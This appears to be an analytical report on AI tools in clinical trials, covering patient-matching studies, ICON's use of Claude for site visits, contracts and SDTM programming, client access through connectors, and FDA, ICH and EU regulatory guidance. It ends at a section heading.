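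The counts below come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, and the rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). The last row is calculated from the counts.

| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
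| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The 4,476 patients were split about equally between the two groups. The main outcome was the time it took to establish that a patient was eligible, and the AI-assisted group reached that point at about 1.78 times the rate of the manual group. The last row is informative because the staff who phoned patients didn't know which method had found them. The AI-assisted list was longer, and the people on it were about as likely to join as those on the manual list.

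Unlu concluded that AI could almost halve the time a trial takes to enrol. That may be right for a trial with many unread charts and too few people to read them. Both groups had the same fixed period for screening. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in an earlier test the tool was only a little more accurate than staff, at 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria against 91.7% to 100%. So most of the gain probably came from reading charts faster. With more time, the manual group would have found many of the same patients, and once a hospital has read every chart, the tool can add only the patients its staff missed.

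The enrolment numbers are also small. With 35 patients enrolled against 19, the true effect could be anything from about 5% more enrolments to three times as many. The 16 extra patients came from 174 extra names on the call list, about 11 names per patient, so a hospital that buys the software without hiring callers may enrol far fewer extra patients. The study took place in one hospital group. The heart failure trial was testing a way to get patients onto established treatments, which is easier to agree to than taking an unproven drug. Mass General Brigham discloses that Unlu and two senior colleagues hold shares in a company called AIwithCare. These caveats don't invalidate the result, and few AI tools in this field have evidence as good.

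### From TrialGPT to the systems of 2026

Tests have changed a lot since the original evaluation of TrialGPT, in which Jin and colleagues used short descriptions of 183 invented patients. Three doctors checked 1,015 of TrialGPT's judgements on single criteria and found 87.3% correct, just below the doctors' individual scores of 88.7% to 90%. In a small user test, TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6%.

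A score of 87.3% for each criterion means a much lower score for a whole patient. If a trial has 20 criteria and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 7%. That figure understates real performance, because many of the errors were harmless, such as confusing "not applicable" with "not enough information". Even so, the way errors add up across criteria explains why later studies score whole patients.

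TrialGPT 2.0 came out in September 2026. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month trial run of the system alongside a tumour board, a regular meeting of cancer specialists, at the University of Illinois. For each of 27 patients, staff and the system separately listed possible trials, and the board chose from both lists, making 54 recommendations. The system alone had found 37 of these, staff alone had found nine, and both had found the other eight. Ten patients would have had no recommendation without the system.

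The board also turned down most of the system's 339 suggestions. Clinicians judged only 12 to be ineligible, but they recommended just 45. For the rest, the patient was eligible but the clinicians thought they shouldn't join, for instance because they were too frail for the treatment or a standard drug was a better choice. A sponsor that counts eligible patients from records will overestimate how many it can enroll for the same reason.

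In three cases the board recommended only trials that the system had rejected or ranked too low. The system had ruled one patient out of a trial for people without earlier treatment because the record showed chemotherapy. The doctors realised that the chemotherapy had been given for a misdiagnosis, so the lung tumour was in effect untreated. In another case the patient had received treatment between a particular drug and the trial, which the protocol didn't allow. The doctors kept that trial on the list, but a clinical research associate would probably support the system's assessment, since a site can't simply waive an entry criterion.

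Fang and colleagues didn't follow patients as far as enrolment. Their headline result was a 55% cut in screening time across nine trials, from 130 seconds to 58 per patient, but this excludes the time spent reading the patient's history, which is usually the slow part. The main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model well behind today's best. Newer models from OpenAI and Google performed similarly in the same system, so a better model may add less than expected, at least on these tests.

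Another 2026 study found almost no time saving. Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and others randomly assigned the charts of 355 people with lung or bowel cancer to review by staff alone or by staff with an AI tool. Accuracy was 76.5% with the tool and 71.1% without it, with most of the improvement on biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Staff took 37.4 minutes per chart with the tool and 37.8 without it. The tool on its own was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. Mendel.ai paid for the study.

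The gap between 37 minutes and Rosenthal's 43 seconds is hard to explain. Perhaps staff in the newer study still read the whole chart, while Rosenthal's checked only the model's answers. Checking only the answers is faster but relies much more on the model being right, and Parikh and colleagues found that staff sometimes accepted its mistakes.

Although this isn't settled, TrialGPT 2.0 is already in routine use at some of the centres that tested it, and Mount Sinai in New York is using a system called PRISM to screen cancer patients across several hospitals, according to MDLinx's *Inside the shift*.

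### What screening cannot fix

A much larger randomised trial, at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, found no benefit. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) tested software that read scan reports for signs that a cancer had progressed and the patient would soon need a new treatment, then emailed the patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetics. Among 20,707 patients, 2.20% of those in the email group enrolled in a trial, against 2.03% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For half of the email group, a research assistant removed unsuitable patients before the emails went out, but this made no difference either.

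*From matching to facilitation* (Yaacov, Levi and Peled, 2026) takes this as a sign that matching no longer holds enrolment back. I think that reads too much into it. The Dana-Farber software predicted when a patient would need treatment, and it caught only 52% of those moments. It didn't check full entry criteria, and the research assistant rejected 23% of the emails it proposed, most often because the patient had uncontrolled brain tumours or no tumour the trial could measure. The doctors also worked at a leading research centre, where a fifth of patients starting a new drug treatment joined a trial without any email. Dana-Farber emailed its matches to these doctors, whereas Mass General Brigham gave its list to people whose job was to phone the patients on it.

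Yaacov and his co-authors are more credible on what happens after a patient is matched to a trial, because they run a cancer centre's AI unit and recruit patients themselves. They write that a proper consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients refuse because they fear being assigned to the wrong treatment, because the person who drives them is exhausted, or because they don't want to spend their remaining time on extra scans and blood tests.

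If 7.6% of eligible patients join, as in the heart failure figures, the hospital with 50 eligible patients would enroll about three of the 40 it finds on the middle setting. With perfect software, it would find all 50 and enroll about four. If it stayed on the middle setting but twice the share of patients agreed to join, it would enroll about six. Cancer trials have different rates, but wherever most people decline, better software can add few participants.

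Perfect software can't add to the 50 either. If two trials at the hospital are looking for the same patients, screening may find each patient twice, but usually only one trial can enroll them. And if no one ordered a genetic test for a patient, the model has no result to read.

Yaacov and colleagues propose remedies that may be more useful to ICON than the rest of their argument. They want AI to prepare plain-language summaries and visit schedules, check travel and insurance before the doctor raises the trial, and record why patients decline. A CRO can do much of this because it helps write the trial's materials and doesn't need the records of people who haven't joined.

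Finding patients still matters because many are never asked to join a trial. Winship Cancer Institute points out that fewer than one in ten adults with cancer join one, though most say they would be willing.

### Which patients the software misses

Older people, ethnic minorities and rural patients are often under-represented in cancer trials. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) suggests that screening every patient for many trials could help, because selection would depend less on which patients a doctor happens to think of. That is plausible only if the software works as well for these groups as for other patients.

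According to Winship Cancer Institute, prescreening errors affect under-represented groups more, because their records are more often scattered between health systems or missing standard details. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that developers have tested the main systems mostly on records in English, which matters for ICON because it runs trials in dozens of countries.

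There are few direct measurements. Unlu's team compared the race, gender and ethnicity of patients enrolled through each method and found no significant differences. But only 54 patients enrolled, so the comparison could have missed a large difference, and it couldn't show who had been overlooked.

Suppose that 40 of the hospital's 50 eligible patients have complete records and the other ten have had much of their care elsewhere. If the software finds 90% of the first group and half of the second, it finds 41 patients, a respectable overall sensitivity of 82%. That figure doesn't show that people with scattered records make up 20% of eligible patients but only 12% of those on the list.

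To detect it, a hospital has to look at the people its software rejected. Staff can read a random sample of those charts from each group and count the eligible patients. They will need a fairly large sample. On the middle setting, only ten of the 922 rejected patients were eligible, so reading 100 charts would turn up about one.

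## Giving Claude to ICON's staff and clients

The agreement should affect contracts, monitoring and programming sooner than enrolment, because ICON can change how its own employees work but needs a hospital's cooperation to search patient records. ICON already had AI tools for some of this work, and the gains it reported in October 2026 come largely from those tools.

### What each group receives

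Developers get Claude Code, which can change a company's software from a written description. It finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. ICON's developers maintain systems such as HORIZON, its study start-up platform. One of them might ask Claude Code to add a warning for when a hospital's contract is ready but its ethics approval has expired, then check the new code before releasing it.

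The "knowledge teams" get the general version of Claude, for reading, analysis and drafting. ICON hasn't said which tasks, but bidding for work is a likely one. Drug makers' requests for proposals rose 22% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to AllMind's transcript of the July call. More of the biotech requests were "ballpark" enquiries, which lead to a contract less often. Claude could draft rough bids from earlier ones, so that ICON spends less on bids it probably won't win.

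These staff will also have Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ICON is giving to everyone. Both products can summarise a report or draft an email, and ICON has not said when staff should use which.

Scientific and clinical teams get Claude Science, the workbench for researchers. Much drug development research concerns molecules and laboratory data, but a CRO's scientists more often need to know how earlier trials measured an outcome or which side effects to expect. A scientist planning a bowel disease trial might now read 30 papers to build a table of how many patients recovered on placebo. With an AI research tool, the scientist could start from a draft table and check each number against its paper. ICON has not published examples of its own.

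Balfe told analysts in July that ICON judges its technology by how few systems and clicks people need. That fits his preference for building models into existing work processes, so an employee may use Claude without opening it. This could change tasks such as preparing a site visit, negotiating a contract and converting trial data.

### A CRA prepares a site visit

Suppose a CRA is about to visit a hospital with 12 patients in a trial. The CRA reviews the last visit report, unfinished actions, unanswered data queries, safety reports and drug supply records. These may be in several systems, and the most useful facts often come from comparing them. For example, two patients may have joined after an amendment took effect at the hospital but signed the old consent form. To notice that, the CRA has to compare the amendment's approval date with the patients' consent dates and the version numbers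 on their forms.

Meridian, ICON's system for CRAs, is meant to do much of this reading beforehand. In the example, its agents could compare the dates and put the two patients at the top of the CRA's home page, with a draft note to the hospital. The CRA would still have to look at the signed forms, ask the study nurse what happened and decide whether other patients were affected.

If the paperwork for each visit fell from six hours to three, a CRA who makes eight visits a month would save 24 hours, or three working days. ICON could use that time to assign the CRA more hospitals, which would save money. It could also have the CRA stay longer at hospitals with problems, which is more likely to help the trial because the CRA would have time to find out why enrolment has stopped. Meridian's advice on how long to stay suggests that ICON wants to use some of the time for these longer visits.

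Edgeman's summary of the October call gives no results for Meridian.

### A lawyer negotiates a site contract

Contract staff handle budgets as well as legal wording. A job advert, ICON's *site Contracts Analyst*, lists the duties as adapting global templates to local rules, working out the hospital's budget, negotiating the language and the price, and tracking each agreement. The analyst is also the main contact with ICON's lawyers.

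Suppose a hospital returns a contract with 14 changes. The analyst or lawyer finds the last contract ICON signed with that hospital and compares the two. Nine of the changes restore wording that ICON accepted two years ago, and three more are routine. The other two are harder. The hospital wants the sponsor to pay without limit for any injury the trial causes, and it wants more money for each MRI scan.

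ICON's *Rethink site contracting with SmartDraft* describes a tool that finds and retrieves suitable earlier contracts, with ICON's legal and contracting staff overseeing the result. SmartDraft connects to HORIZON, so study teams and sponsors can see how each contract is progressing. If SmartDraft had put the hospital's earlier wording into the first draft, the hospital would have had no reason to make nine of its changes. Claude could also compare the three routine changes with wording ICON's lawyers have approved, and draft a reply.

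The injury clause still has to go to the sponsor. The price of the scan can't be taken from an old contract either. Balfe said in July that medical procedure costs were rising quickly, most of all in the United States, and gave MRI scans as his example.

A better first draft can save much more time than faster drafting. Suppose a negotiation takes five rounds of 14 days, and in each round ICON works for one day and waits 13 days for the hospital or the sponsor. If ICON's work took no time, the contract would be ready in 65 days instead of 70, a saving of 7%. If the first draft were good enough to remove one round, it would save 14 days, or 20%.

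Standard contracts can also save some negotiating time without AI. IQVIA's *Optimizing Clinical Trial Startup Times* found that, in countries where a national template is optional, hospitals and sponsors tend to agree contracts faster when they use it. Even with a template, the parties may be free to change the wording, and they still have to settle the budget. At the time of the study, Germany planned to make its standard clauses compulsory. In a country that does so, there will be less wording to negotiate with SmartDraft, and the budget will account for more of the delay.

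### A programmer converts trial data to SDTM

Hospitals record a trial's data on electronic forms designed for that trial, so one trial's database may store a patient's weight in a column called WT and another's in BODYWT. The Study Data Tabulation Model, or SDTM, fixes the names of the tables and columns and many of the permitted values. The FDA requires it for most trial data in an application to sell a drug, so that its reviewers can find the same information in the same place whichever company ran the trial.

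Suppose a nurse records a weight of 154 pounds on 3 March 2026. The programmer gives that measurement its own row in the vital signs table, which includes these columns:

| SDTM column | Value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| VSTESTCD | WEIGHT | The measurement |
| VSORRES | 154 | The result as recorded |
| VSORRESU | LB | The original unit |
| VSSTRESN | 69.85 | The result in the standard unit |
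| VSSTRESU | kg | The standard unit |
| VSDTC | 2026-03-03 | The date |

If the form also had the patient's height and pulse, its single row of data would become three rows.

A specialist first writes a specification of where each item on the forms should go. The programmer turns it into code, usually in the statistical languages SAS or R. A second programmer often writes the same conversion independently, and the two compare their results. Much of the difficulty is in the exceptions, such as a side effect recorded with a month but no day, a laboratory that changed its units halfway through the trial, or a patient who was screened twice.

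An agent such as ICON's CodeGen writes code from the specification, and the programmer then runs it, investigates the errors and deals with the exceptions. Writing this code is a good task for a language model because the rules are public, the specification is already in writing, and software can test much of the output. Negotiating a contract has none of these advantages, since another party has to agree to the result.

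### The October results

Balfe gave figures for two of these three tasks, and for start-up as a whole, on the October call. All of them come from Edgeman's summary:

| Work | Reported change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SDTM programming | Cycle times down 28% on in-scope studies | Agents in production since February 2026 |
| Study start-up | Throughput up about 30% | Year to date |
| Site contracts | Cycle times down 10%, with another 20% sought | Over the year |

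The SDTM figure is the strongest of the three because Balfe tied it to a specific tool and task. The agents had been running for more than five months when ICON announced the Anthropic deal, so the agreement can't have caused the gain. Claude may improve the agents later, but the baseline for measuring that improvement would already include the 28% gain.

The reduction also applies only to "in-scope" studies, so the average saving across all of ICON's studies could be smaller. If SDTM programming takes ten weeks and ICON uses the agents on four of every ten studies, the time falls to 7.2 weeks on those four, but the average across all ten falls by only 11%, to about 8.9 weeks. ICON may also have started with the simplest studies, as most companies would, and the agents could save less time on harder ones. Edgeman's summary does not include the number of studies in scope or how ICON chose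 them.

A shorter cycle time doesn't necessarily mean less labour, either. A programmer who finishes in seven weeks instead of ten may have worked 28% fewer hours, or the same number of hours with fewer interruptions.

The start-up figure is harder to interpret because throughput, the amount of work finished in a given period, can rise without any hospital opening sooner. Suppose ICON has 600 hospitals in start-up and each takes four months, so that 150 open every month. If new business raises the number in start-up to 780 and each still takes four months, 195 will open every month, a 30% rise in throughput. To get the same increase with 600 hospitals, ICON would have to cut the time from four months to about three.

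ICON's gross new business wins in the third quarter were 27% higher than a year earlier, and its net wins had exceeded 1.3 times revenue for four quarters in a row. Some of those trials will not have reached start-up yet, but trials won earlier would have. According to Edgeman, Balfe said only that agents had "aided" the increase, so extra staff and extra demand may also have contributed. The median time from the final protocol to the first open hospital would be more informative.

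The contract figure helps clarify what Balfe meant in July when he spoke of a 30% saving in negotiation time. ICON might already have achieved that saving, or it might have been aiming for 30% in total.

The October numbers fit the second meaning better. If a contract used to take 100 days, a 10% cut brings it to 90. Another 20% brings it to 70 days if ICON measures the second cut from the original time, or 72 if it measures from the reduced time. Either way the total cut is close to 30%. Another explanation is possible, because Balfe spoke of negotiation in July and the October figure covers contracting as a whole. If negotiation takes 30 days out of 90, cutting it by 30% saves nine days, or 10% of the total. Outsiders can't rule that out without ICON's definitions, but it would be an odd coincidence for the remaining target to be exactly the difference between 10% and 30%.

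Little of the 10% can be due to Claude, which was only about to become part of SmartDraft in late July. In January 2025, ICON was already advertising a tool that used past contracts to write nearly final drafts, and SmartDraft appears to be its successor. The further 20% is a better test of what Claude adds.

### Letting clients query ICON from within Claude

ICON's clients are to get access to ICON's insights from within Claude, which is different from what its staff are to get. ICON's July release did not explain how the clients' access will work.

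The usual way to do this is a connector, a link that lets a model send requests to another company's system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. For example, a planner at a drug maker might ask Claude which Polish hospitals would suit a heart failure trial. Claude would check which tools ICON's connector offers and send a request with the country, disease and entry criteria. ICON's server would identify the planner, check what the planner's company has paid for, run the search and return a list. Claude would then combine the list with the drug maker's own documents and write an answer.

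ICON's server has to enforce the permissions, because Claude can't repeat a record that the server never sends it. Telling Claude to keep a competitor's data secret is much weaker, since a model can reveal whatever it receives if someone asks in the right way.

ICON has several reasons to offer this. A planner who sees ICON's recommendations while designing a trial may be more likely to hire ICON to run it. ICON might also charge for the answers, since Balfe told analysts that its AI investments should help it "monetize our existing data assets". And clients can buy Claude themselves, so ICON has to sell them information that Claude lacks, such as how quickly a particular hospital enrolled its last ten patients.

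ICON's own staff may need the connector too. Many of them work inside a client's operation, using that client's systems. Balfe said in July that fees from this work were growing faster than fees from trials ICON runs in full. He described ICON as working at the intersection of what clients do themselves, what ICON does in their systems, and what ICON does in its own. An ICON employee who spends the day in a client's version of Claude would find it useful to have ICON's knowledge there.

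The Next Web called the plan strategically odd, and the danger it had in mind is real. Once ICON's knowledge is one connector among several, a client can ask two CROs the same question and compare the answers on one screen. The client may come to see Claude as the product and ICON as a data supplier behind it. If Anthropic later raised its prices or favoured another supplier, ICON would have less direct contact with its clients to rely on.

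A client could also copy the database by asking enough questions. If each answer lists the 20 best hospitals for one disease in one country, questions about 40 diseases in 50 countries would produce up to 40,000 entries. An AI agent could send those 2,000 questions overnight, far faster than an employee could type them. ICON could limit the number of requests, give ranges instead of exact enrolment rates, and watch for clients who ask about one country after another. These measures would also make the service less useful to honest clients.

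ICON's records weren't secret to begin with, which makes the risk smaller. ICON licensed site performance data to Informa in 2021, and rival CROs have long histories with many of the same hospitals. Someone who copied the list would still lack next month's enrolment figures and the people who know why a hospital has slowed down. Keeping one client's confidential information out of another's answers is a separate and harder problem.

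### What rival CROs are doing

IQVIA, ICON's larger rival, is trying to keep clients on its own platform, IQVIA.ai. The platform has a catalogue of ready-made agents for clinical and commercial work, and IQVIA says it uses MCP connectors to bring approved data sources into "one unified experience". ICON instead plans to make its knowledge available through Claude. IQVIA's approach protects its relationship with clients better, but clients have to learn another system.

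IQVIA says the platform uses Nemotron models from the chip company NVIDIA and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. NVIDIA says one agent directs others that transcribe speech, assign medical codes, extract data and write summaries, while human experts supervise. One use is trial start-up, which often takes about 200 days.

IQVIA has also worked on how trial agreements are processed after they are signed. Its *Advancing Clinical Trial Financial Management Through Intelligent Flexible Solutions* (2025) says that staff still do this largely by hand, and that their errors can cause late or incorrect payments to hospitals. The paper announced an AI tool to read the agreements into IQVIA's payment software. Hospitals might value that more than faster drafting, since waiting months for payment gives them a good reason to refuse the next trial.

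Syneos Health, another CRO, worked with the consultancy BCG to build its AI platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud. BCG says the platform supports more than 20 AI teams and puts tools into production seven times faster, though BCG is describing its own work for a client. Thermo Fisher, which owns the CRO PPD, announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025, and Parexel has worked with the data company Palantir.

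These agreements make it unlikely that a good model will set ICON apart for long. Balfe has credited ICON's AI-enabled platform with attracting and keeping customers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ICON Q3 2026* (2026). ICON's record results for the quarter include net business wins of $3.15 billion, but they don't show how many clients chose ICON for its AI. In July, Balfe said that hospital fees and similar costs were inflating the value of new contracts.

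### Who keeps the savings

ICON needs savings more than it did in 2025. Its adjusted EBITDA, roughly operating profit before depreciation and some unusual costs, fell from 20.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 15.9% a year later. Managers blamed part of the fall on pass-through costs, such as payments to hospitals. ICON bills these to clients at little or no profit, so they raise revenue but lower the margin.

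They can't explain the whole fall, because profit also shrank in dollars, from $417.8 million to $327.2 million. Price competition is another cause, according to *ICON (ICLR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Nigel Clerkin, ICON's finance chief, said in July that the midpoint of ICON's 2026 forecast implied that the fees it earns for its own work would fall by about 2%.

The margin recovered to 16.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Clerkin attributed the improvement to cost control and the mix of business, and Edgeman's summary does not credit AI with any of it.

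Whether AI improves ICON's margin depends on how clients pay. Edgeman reports that ICON wants some of its closest client relationships to include gain-sharing, in which the CRO and the client divide the money saved by better productivity. Suppose ICON charges $100 an hour for a 1,000-hour programming job that costs it $84 an hour, and an agent then cuts the work to 720 hours.

| How the client pays | Client's bill | ICON's staff cost | ICON's profit |
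|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, before the agent | $100,000 | $84,000 | $16,000 |
| By the hour, with the agent | $72,000 | $60,480 | $11,520 |
| Saving split equally | $86,000 | $60,480 | $25,520 |
| Fixed price, unchanged | $100,000 | $60,480 | $39,520 |

If ICON bills by the hour, the agent cuts its profit by more than a quarter, before the cost of the software. With gain-sharing, both sides do better than before if the software and the extra checking cost ICON less than $9,520. The table also assumes that ICON finds other paid work for the programmers or no longer employs them. If they sit idle, ICON still pays them for the 280 hours saved.

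Gain-sharing needs an agreed starting point, and each side has a reason to argue about it. If ICON persuades the client that the job would have taken 1,200 hours, it collects a share of a saving that never happened. In the next contract, the client will probably insist that 720 hours is now normal. Several CROs are buying similar tools and competing on price, so clients are likely to end up with most of the savings, and ICON will keep them only while it stays ahead of the other CROs.

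### Jobs

ICON promotes some of its agents as a way to avoid hiring. On its Orbis page, it offers clients the chance to "scale without adding headcount" and says its contract agent frees legal staff for other work. In the July release, ICON said automation would move its people to "higher-value work".

ICON's workforce has shrunk slightly, but there is no sign that Claude is the reason. ICON had about 41,250 employees at the end of March 2025 and about 40,200 at the end of June 2026, a drop of 2.5%. The later count came four weeks before the Anthropic deal and just after ICON sold Symphony Health, so it would exclude staff who moved with that business. Clerkin said cost cuts would have more effect in the second half of 2026, but he described them as part of ICON's constant adjustment of its staffing and did not connect them to AI.

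If agents do reduce the need for staff, the first effect may be fewer new jobs. Suppose ICON's contract work grows by 10% and each analyst handles 10% more of it. Nobody loses a job, but ICON doesn't hire the extra analysts it would otherwise have needed. Those jobs would often have gone to juniors, who learn by adapting templates and writing routine SDTM code. ICON will still need experienced people to judge an unusual injury clause or a strange laboratory value, and it will have to train them on work it hasn't given to agents.

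## Checking Claude's work and protecting trial data

The time ICON saves by drafting with Claude depends partly on how long its staff spend checking the drafts. Staff should check more carefully where a mistake could do more harm. A safety report should get a thorough review because a missed error could put patients at risk, but reviewing every meeting summary that thoroughly would use up the time saved.

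### Matching the check to the harm

| Use | What a serious error could do | A proportionate check |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Someone misses a deadline or does the wrong task | A person who attended reads it |
| Site ranking | The sponsor pays to open a hospital that enrols few patients and misses a better one | ICON tests the tool on past trials, and a planner reviews each list |
| Briefing for a site visit | A consent problem goes unnoticed until the next visit | The CRA opens the records behind each warning, and checks the consent forms even if there is no warning |
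| Safety report | Regulators and doctors learn too late that a drug is dangerous | A trained assessor compares every report with the patient's records |
| Analysis program | The trial reports the wrong result | A second programmer writes the program independently, and the two compare results |

It also matters whether anyone would notice the mistake. People who were at a meeting will probably spot an invented decision in the summary. But nobody will notice if a ranking leaves out a good hospital, so the planner should also look at a few hospitals just below the cutoff.

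Sponsors generally have seven days to tell regulators about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days for other serious ones. If a draft leaves out the night a patient spent on a ventilator, the sponsor may apply the 15-day deadline and report the case eight days late. The draft will still read well, so the assessor has to compare it with the hospital's notes.

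An error in an analysis program can affect the results for every patient in a trial, while an error in a safety report affects the record of only one. Double programming is a good defence only if the two programs are independent. If the analysis plan is vague about which blood pressure reading counts as the starting value, and both programmers ask Claude for the code, both may get the same wrong reading of the plan. Their results will then match, and comparing them won't reveal the error. At least one of the programmers should therefore work without Claude.

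### Good clinical practice

The main international rulebook for running trials is E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug industry groups. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its current version, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), on 14 July. Under this guideline, a sponsor can hand any of its trial work to a CRO but keeps the final responsibility. Veeva, which sells software for trials, adds that the sponsor must document and oversee everything it delegates.

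The guideline's rules for computer systems cover a platform such as Orbis when staff use it for trial work, though the guideline isn't specific to AI. RAPS's *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice* lists new subsections on security, validation, the release of systems built for a particular trial, system failures, technical support and user management. Validation means testing a system against written requirements, and keeping records of the tests, before anyone relies on it. Bregnhoj's *Data governance* explains that the sponsor is responsible for the systems it puts in place.

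A drug maker that hires ICON therefore remains responsible if a safety report is wrong, even if the error came from Claude or ICON. It needs enough access to ICON's test results and change records to judge whether the system is suitable, and it should ask for that access in the contract. An inspector may want to see the same records years later.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) contains the most detailed advice on AI. It applies when a company uses AI to produce information that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It is a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, so companies could use another approach that satisfies the law.

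The FDA's guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and writing a submission, provided it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. That condition matters more than whether a use is called operational. A meeting summary is clearly outside the guidance, and a site ranking usually is too. A briefing for a site visit is harder to place, because it is part of an internal workflow but could lead a CRA to miss a consent problem. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

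The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists dozens of drug guidances from January to 20 October 2026, but not a final version of this one. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the document as a draft. It also mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so reviewers were dealing with AI well before the FDA had written advice on it.

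*CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre added a document on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for 2026. This document could be more useful to ICON than the 2025 draft, because software assurance is about showing that a system works as intended. The centre doesn't have to follow its plans, though.

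Several of the people behind the FDA's AI work have left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide efforts. (Anyone looking for updates should also search for "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.)

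### The seven steps in practice

Suppose ICON runs a trial of a heart drug and wants Claude to read patients' hospital letters for signs of a heart attack, the main outcome of the trial. A committee of cardiologists who don't know which treatment each patient received will judge the possible cases. This use is within the guidance because it helps to produce the evidence that the drug works. The FDA's seven steps might go as follows:

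1. **Define the question.** Which patients may have had a heart attack during the trial?
2. **Define the context of use.** Claude reads every letter and flags possible cases, and the committee decides. Investigators at the hospitals still report the heart attacks they know about, so Claude isn't the only source.
3. **Assess the risk.** The FDA combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence here is high. The influence would also be high if only cases flagged by Claude reached the committee, but the investigators' reports reduce it, so the overall risk is probably medium.
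4. **Plan the test.** ICON describes the model and chooses letters from other trials, in which doctors have already identified the heart attacks. It sets a pass mark in advance, for example that Claude must find 95% of cases and that the lower end of the margin of error must be above 90%.
5. **Carry out the plan.** Claude finds 190 of 200 known heart attacks, or 95%. The margin of error runs from about 91% to 97%, so it passes. With 38 of 40 the score would be the same, but the margin would run from 83% to 99%, and Claude would fail.
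6. **Document the results and any departures from the plan.** If ICON left out 30 scanned letters because nobody could read them, the report has to disclose it.
7. **Decide whether the model is good enough.** If it isn't, ICON can add other evidence, test more rigorously or supply more data, add controls, change the method, or give up this use of Claude.

The FDA's two examples show how much the third step depends on the safeguards around a model. In one, a model alone decides which patients can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction, and the FDA rates the risk as high. In the other, a model checks how full drug vials are. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss this rating and their test plan with it before they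 begin.

Claude's average score can hide a tendency to miss more cases in one group than the other. Suppose the heart drug doesn't prevent heart attacks, and 100 patients in each group have one. If letters about patients on the drug are longer because they also describe its side effects, Claude might miss more heart attacks in them, finding 95 cases in the comparison group but only 85 in the drug group. The drug would then appear to prevent about a tenth of heart attacks. Investigators' reports would recover some of the missing cases, but the test should also compare Claude's accuracy in the two groups, even if that has to wait until the trial is over.

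The fourth step is difficult for anyone who buys a general model, because the FDA asks for details of a pre-trained model's data and how its developer built it. ICON didn't train Claude, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. The FDA says it may ask for less detail about low-risk models, and good test results may make up for some of the missing information. ICON should test Claude on letters that have never been public, because its training data may include published cases.

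### The joint principles and EU law

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA agreed on ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about a drug. The EMA published them as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Most restate the FDA's approach in a sentence or two, which is to define the use clearly, match the testing to the risk, document where data came from, and monitor the model on a schedule. The principles also call for plain-language information for users and patients about what an AI system does and where it falls short.

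The principles call for tests of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions", and the FDA also asks companies in its draft to evaluate the human-AI team and not just the model. If ICON relies on staff to catch Claude's mistakes, it should therefore measure how many they catch.

The EU's AI Act burdens this work less than its reputation suggests. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle won't be in that group. The EU has also postponed those duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amending law to 27 July 2026, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

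The Act's transparency rules already require companies that provide AI systems to mark the text those systems generate so that software can detect it. The mark doesn't show whether a safety report is accurate. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. For Claude, the marking duty falls mainly on Anthropic, though ICON may also count as a provider if it supplies Orbis agents to clients under its own name.

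Privacy law affects ICON's daily work more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. The sponsor needs a legal basis for using the data, may use no more than the purpose requires, and must have a contract with each company that handles it on the sponsor's behalf. Replacing a patient's name with a number helps, but the GDPR usually still applies to the record. A separate bill to change the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

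### "Review, validate, and finalise every output"

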